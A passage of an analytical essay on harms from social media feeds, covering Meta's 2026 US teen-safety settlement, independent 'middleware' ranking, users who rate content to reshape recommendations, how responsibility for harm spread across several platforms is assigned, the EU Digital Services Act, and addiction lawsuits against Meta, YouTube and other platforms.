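A legal settlement in the United States is meant to turn one company's promises into a rule of this kind. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by 52 attorneys general over harm to young users of Facebook and Instagram. It agreed to a default limit of two hours a day across the two apps for under-18s, and to a block between midnight and 6am. Meta (2026) wrote that when teenagers are restricted on one app, "they simply move to another", and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Meta will pay $5.3 billion of the roughly $18 billion settlement only if those two companies introduce a one-hour limit,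 a night block and age checks, and make matching payments. (The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) includes Snap among the rivals that must act.) The California Attorney General says that if other platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and its night block will run from 10pm to 7am.

The clause gives Meta a reason to lobby its rivals, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's $18 billion settlement to close US lawsuit*. But if they agree, Meta has to pay another $5.3 billion and accept tighter limits, so it gains from their agreement only if being the one restricted company would hurt it more. The tighter limit may also change little for some teenagers. Meta describes it as one hour per app, so someone who already spends an hour each on Instagram and Facebook could carry on as before.

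The settlement could test the claim that teenagers just move to other apps. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judge signed it on 26 August, giving Meta six months to make the product changes. If TikTok and YouTube have not adopted similar limits by then, researchers could see whether teenagers' time on those apps rises by as much as their time on Meta's apps falls. Aridor's results suggest that it would rise by much less, though each of his participants lost an app while other people kept it. Florida rejected the deal, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*, so its teenagers could serve as a comparison group. The researchers would need to follow the same people across several companies' apps.

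Common rules bind only the companies that the authority behind them can reach. In one version of Critch's story, some countries loosen their regulations to attract automated companies, and stricter countries then have to do the same or lose influence. The equivalent for feeds would be an app that operates from abroad and ignores the limits.

### Choosing who ranks the feed

Another proposal, sometimes called "middleware", is to separate ranking from the platforms. The platform would still hold the posts and the links between friends, but an independent service would choose the order in which posts appear. *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke, 2025) models such an ecosystem to examine how it would divide the benefits among users, creators and platforms.

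The advantage is that someone who dislikes TikTok's ranking could replace it without leaving their friends on TikTok. This would weaken the hold of an established app with a mediocre algorithm. It would not help the students who want everybody to quit, because they would still need to be on the app. The ranking services would also need income, and one funded by advertising would have the same reason as the platform to pursue engagement.

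People might also choose badly. In Zheng and colleagues' simulated markets, about a third of the users did, even with software to compare the platforms for them.

Meta's settlement offers very limited choice. Teenagers will be able to pick a chronological feed, and parents can make it the default, but Meta does not have to give up personalised recommendations, according to Anadolu Agency's *EXPLAINER*. Meta will supply both feeds, and Guess and colleagues found that the chronological one shows more content from untrustworthy sources.

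### Users who rate on one another's behalf

Users can also try to change a recommender through the data they give it. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) study people who deliberately like or watch content they believe the algorithm suppresses, to help that content reach others who would enjoy it. Of the 100 users they surveyed, 32 had interacted with content, or avoided interacting with it, to influence other people's feeds.

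Their model arranges everybody's ratings in a matrix, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The recommender cannot ask everyone about everything, so it learns only the strongest patterns in the matrix. The strength of a pattern is its *singular value*. When a group of users likes one item that nobody else rates, this is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sum_u r_u^2}$$

where $r_u$ is user $u$'s rating. The recommender ignores any pattern whose strength is no greater than a limit $\alpha$.

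Suppose 100 readers love a thriller and nine others love a poetry book. Everyone rates their favourite 1 and the other book 0, so the patterns have strengths of 10 and 3. If $\alpha$ is 4, the recommender misses the taste for poetry and offers all 109 readers the thriller. Some thriller readers then rate the poetry book 0.9 to help the poetry readers.

| Thriller readers who help | Strength of the weaker pattern | Book offered to poetry readers |
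|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | Thriller |
| 20 | 4.6 | Poetry book |
| 100 | 2.2 | Thriller |

With 20 helpers, the recommender identifies two tastes. The helpers still get the thriller because they rate it higher. If all 100 join in, the two books receive such similar ratings that the recommender no longer identifies a separate taste for poetry, and the campaign fails.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that such a campaign succeeds under certain conditions. The false ratings must be high enough to make the neglected taste visible, but lower than the rating any majority user gives to a favourite item. The neglected users then get what they want and nobody gets a worse recommendation. Their method for calculating a suitable rating still works if the campaigners' estimates of the necessary quantities are slightly wrong.

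They tested a similar strategy on data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and rate books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then trained it again on data in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books had also added niche ones. Recommendations for the targeted readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy fell very little. A real campaign would struggle to recruit 80% of a site's mainstream readers, though the small example suggests that fewer may sometimes be enough.

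The 20 helpers raise total engagement, measured here as the sum of all ratings, from 109 to 127, so a platform whose revenue depends on total engagement can profit from the protest. Organised rating is therefore a remedy when a platform has overlooked a group's tastes, but a poor way to oppose one that keeps people watching things they regret. For that, users would have to withhold engagement together, which Bursztyn and colleagues could not arrange even by offering payment. Fedorova and colleagues add that bots and people who organise mass negative reviews can use the same effect as their campaigners.

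### Who answers for a joint harm

Calling the ecosystem an agent can hide the people who make its decisions. Saying that "the algorithm wants outrage" leaves out the employees at X who gave a predicted reply ten times the weight of a like. Those employees could have chosen different weights, and their managers could have told them to.

Holding a company responsible is easier to justify than blaming the ecosystem, because a company can be a group agent. It can consider reasons, pay damages and change its product. The ecosystem has no money of its own and no procedure for deciding to behave differently, so blaming it leaves nobody with a duty to act.

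Refusing to blame anything larger than a company also has a drawback. Suppose four apps each keep a teenager awake for an extra 25 minutes every night. Losing 25 minutes of sleep does little damage, but losing 100 does a lot. Each company can truthfully say that its app would have done little damage on its own. Critch describes one explanation for such outcomes, in which many agents played a significant part and none was the main cause. That explanation is accurate here, but it doesn't settle who should do something about the problem.

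That question can be answered without inventing a fifth agent. A company can share responsibility if it knew, or could easily have found out, that its users were also losing sleep to other apps, and if it could have reduced its own part or supported a common limit. Companies may not be free to arrange such a limit, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Critch mentions antitrust law when he explains why his imagined boards fail to bargain. Some of the responsibility for joint harms therefore falls on governments, which can impose a limit that companies could not lawfully agree on.

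### Systemic risk, one platform at a time

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires every very large platform (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess the systemic risks of its own service each year and take steps to reduce them. The duty covers risks from the platform's design, including its recommender, and from how people use it. In the sleep example, the regulator could receive four accurate reports of 25 minutes each, but no report of the combined 100 minutes. The Act allows the European Commission to invite several platforms to draw up a joint code of conduct when they share a serious risk, but such codes are voluntary.

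Enforcement also proceeds company by company. In the summer of 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that Meta had not done enough about the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram, and that TikTok gave minors' accounts too little protection, according to e-Enfance's *Meta forced to strengthen protection for teenagers in the United States* (2026). Neither view is a final decision that the company broke the law. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, in a case that did not specifically concern minors.

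Mbioh, who locates agency in the relation between user and platform, criticises the Act on different grounds, arguing that the law should govern that relation itself. The criticism seems overstated, because the Act already requires risk assessments to cover how people use a service. A regulator who accepted Mbioh's account would still have to order some person or company to make a change. The larger gap is that no single company's assessment covers the combined effect of multiple platforms.

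### Addictive design in court

American courts have so far examined the design choices of individual companies. According to Anadolu Agency, the states that sued Meta objected to infinite scrolling, constant notifications, visible "like" counts and personalised recommendations, as well as to harmful posts by other users. Meta denied the allegations, and its settlement ended the trial without a verdict or an admission of wrongdoing.

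The settlement leaves much of that design in place. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes the Stanford researcher Jennifer King, who notes that the settlement does not address infinite scroll. In PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, the former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar compares the time limit to allowing a child two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day, because harmful recommendations can still appear within those two hours. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal data and will check whether Meta keeps its promises, but Bansal and Hendrix report that most of the auditor's recommendations will not be binding. Meta could also keep all its promises while teenagers spent just as long on feeds elsewhere.

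Individual plaintiffs have sued several companies together. On 25 March 2026 (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026), a Los Angeles jury found both Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The jury could find two rivals at fault for harm to the same person without treating them as a single agent or finding that they had planned anything together.

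A second Los Angeles case shows how settlements can break up a claim of joint harm. Two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube. They say they began using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other apps at around 9, and they blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. The companies deny designing their apps to addict young people. *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that all of them except Snap had settled with both teenagers by the end of October 2026. If the case reaches a verdict, the jury will have to judge Snap's part in habits that the plaintiffs say they developed on four companies' apps.
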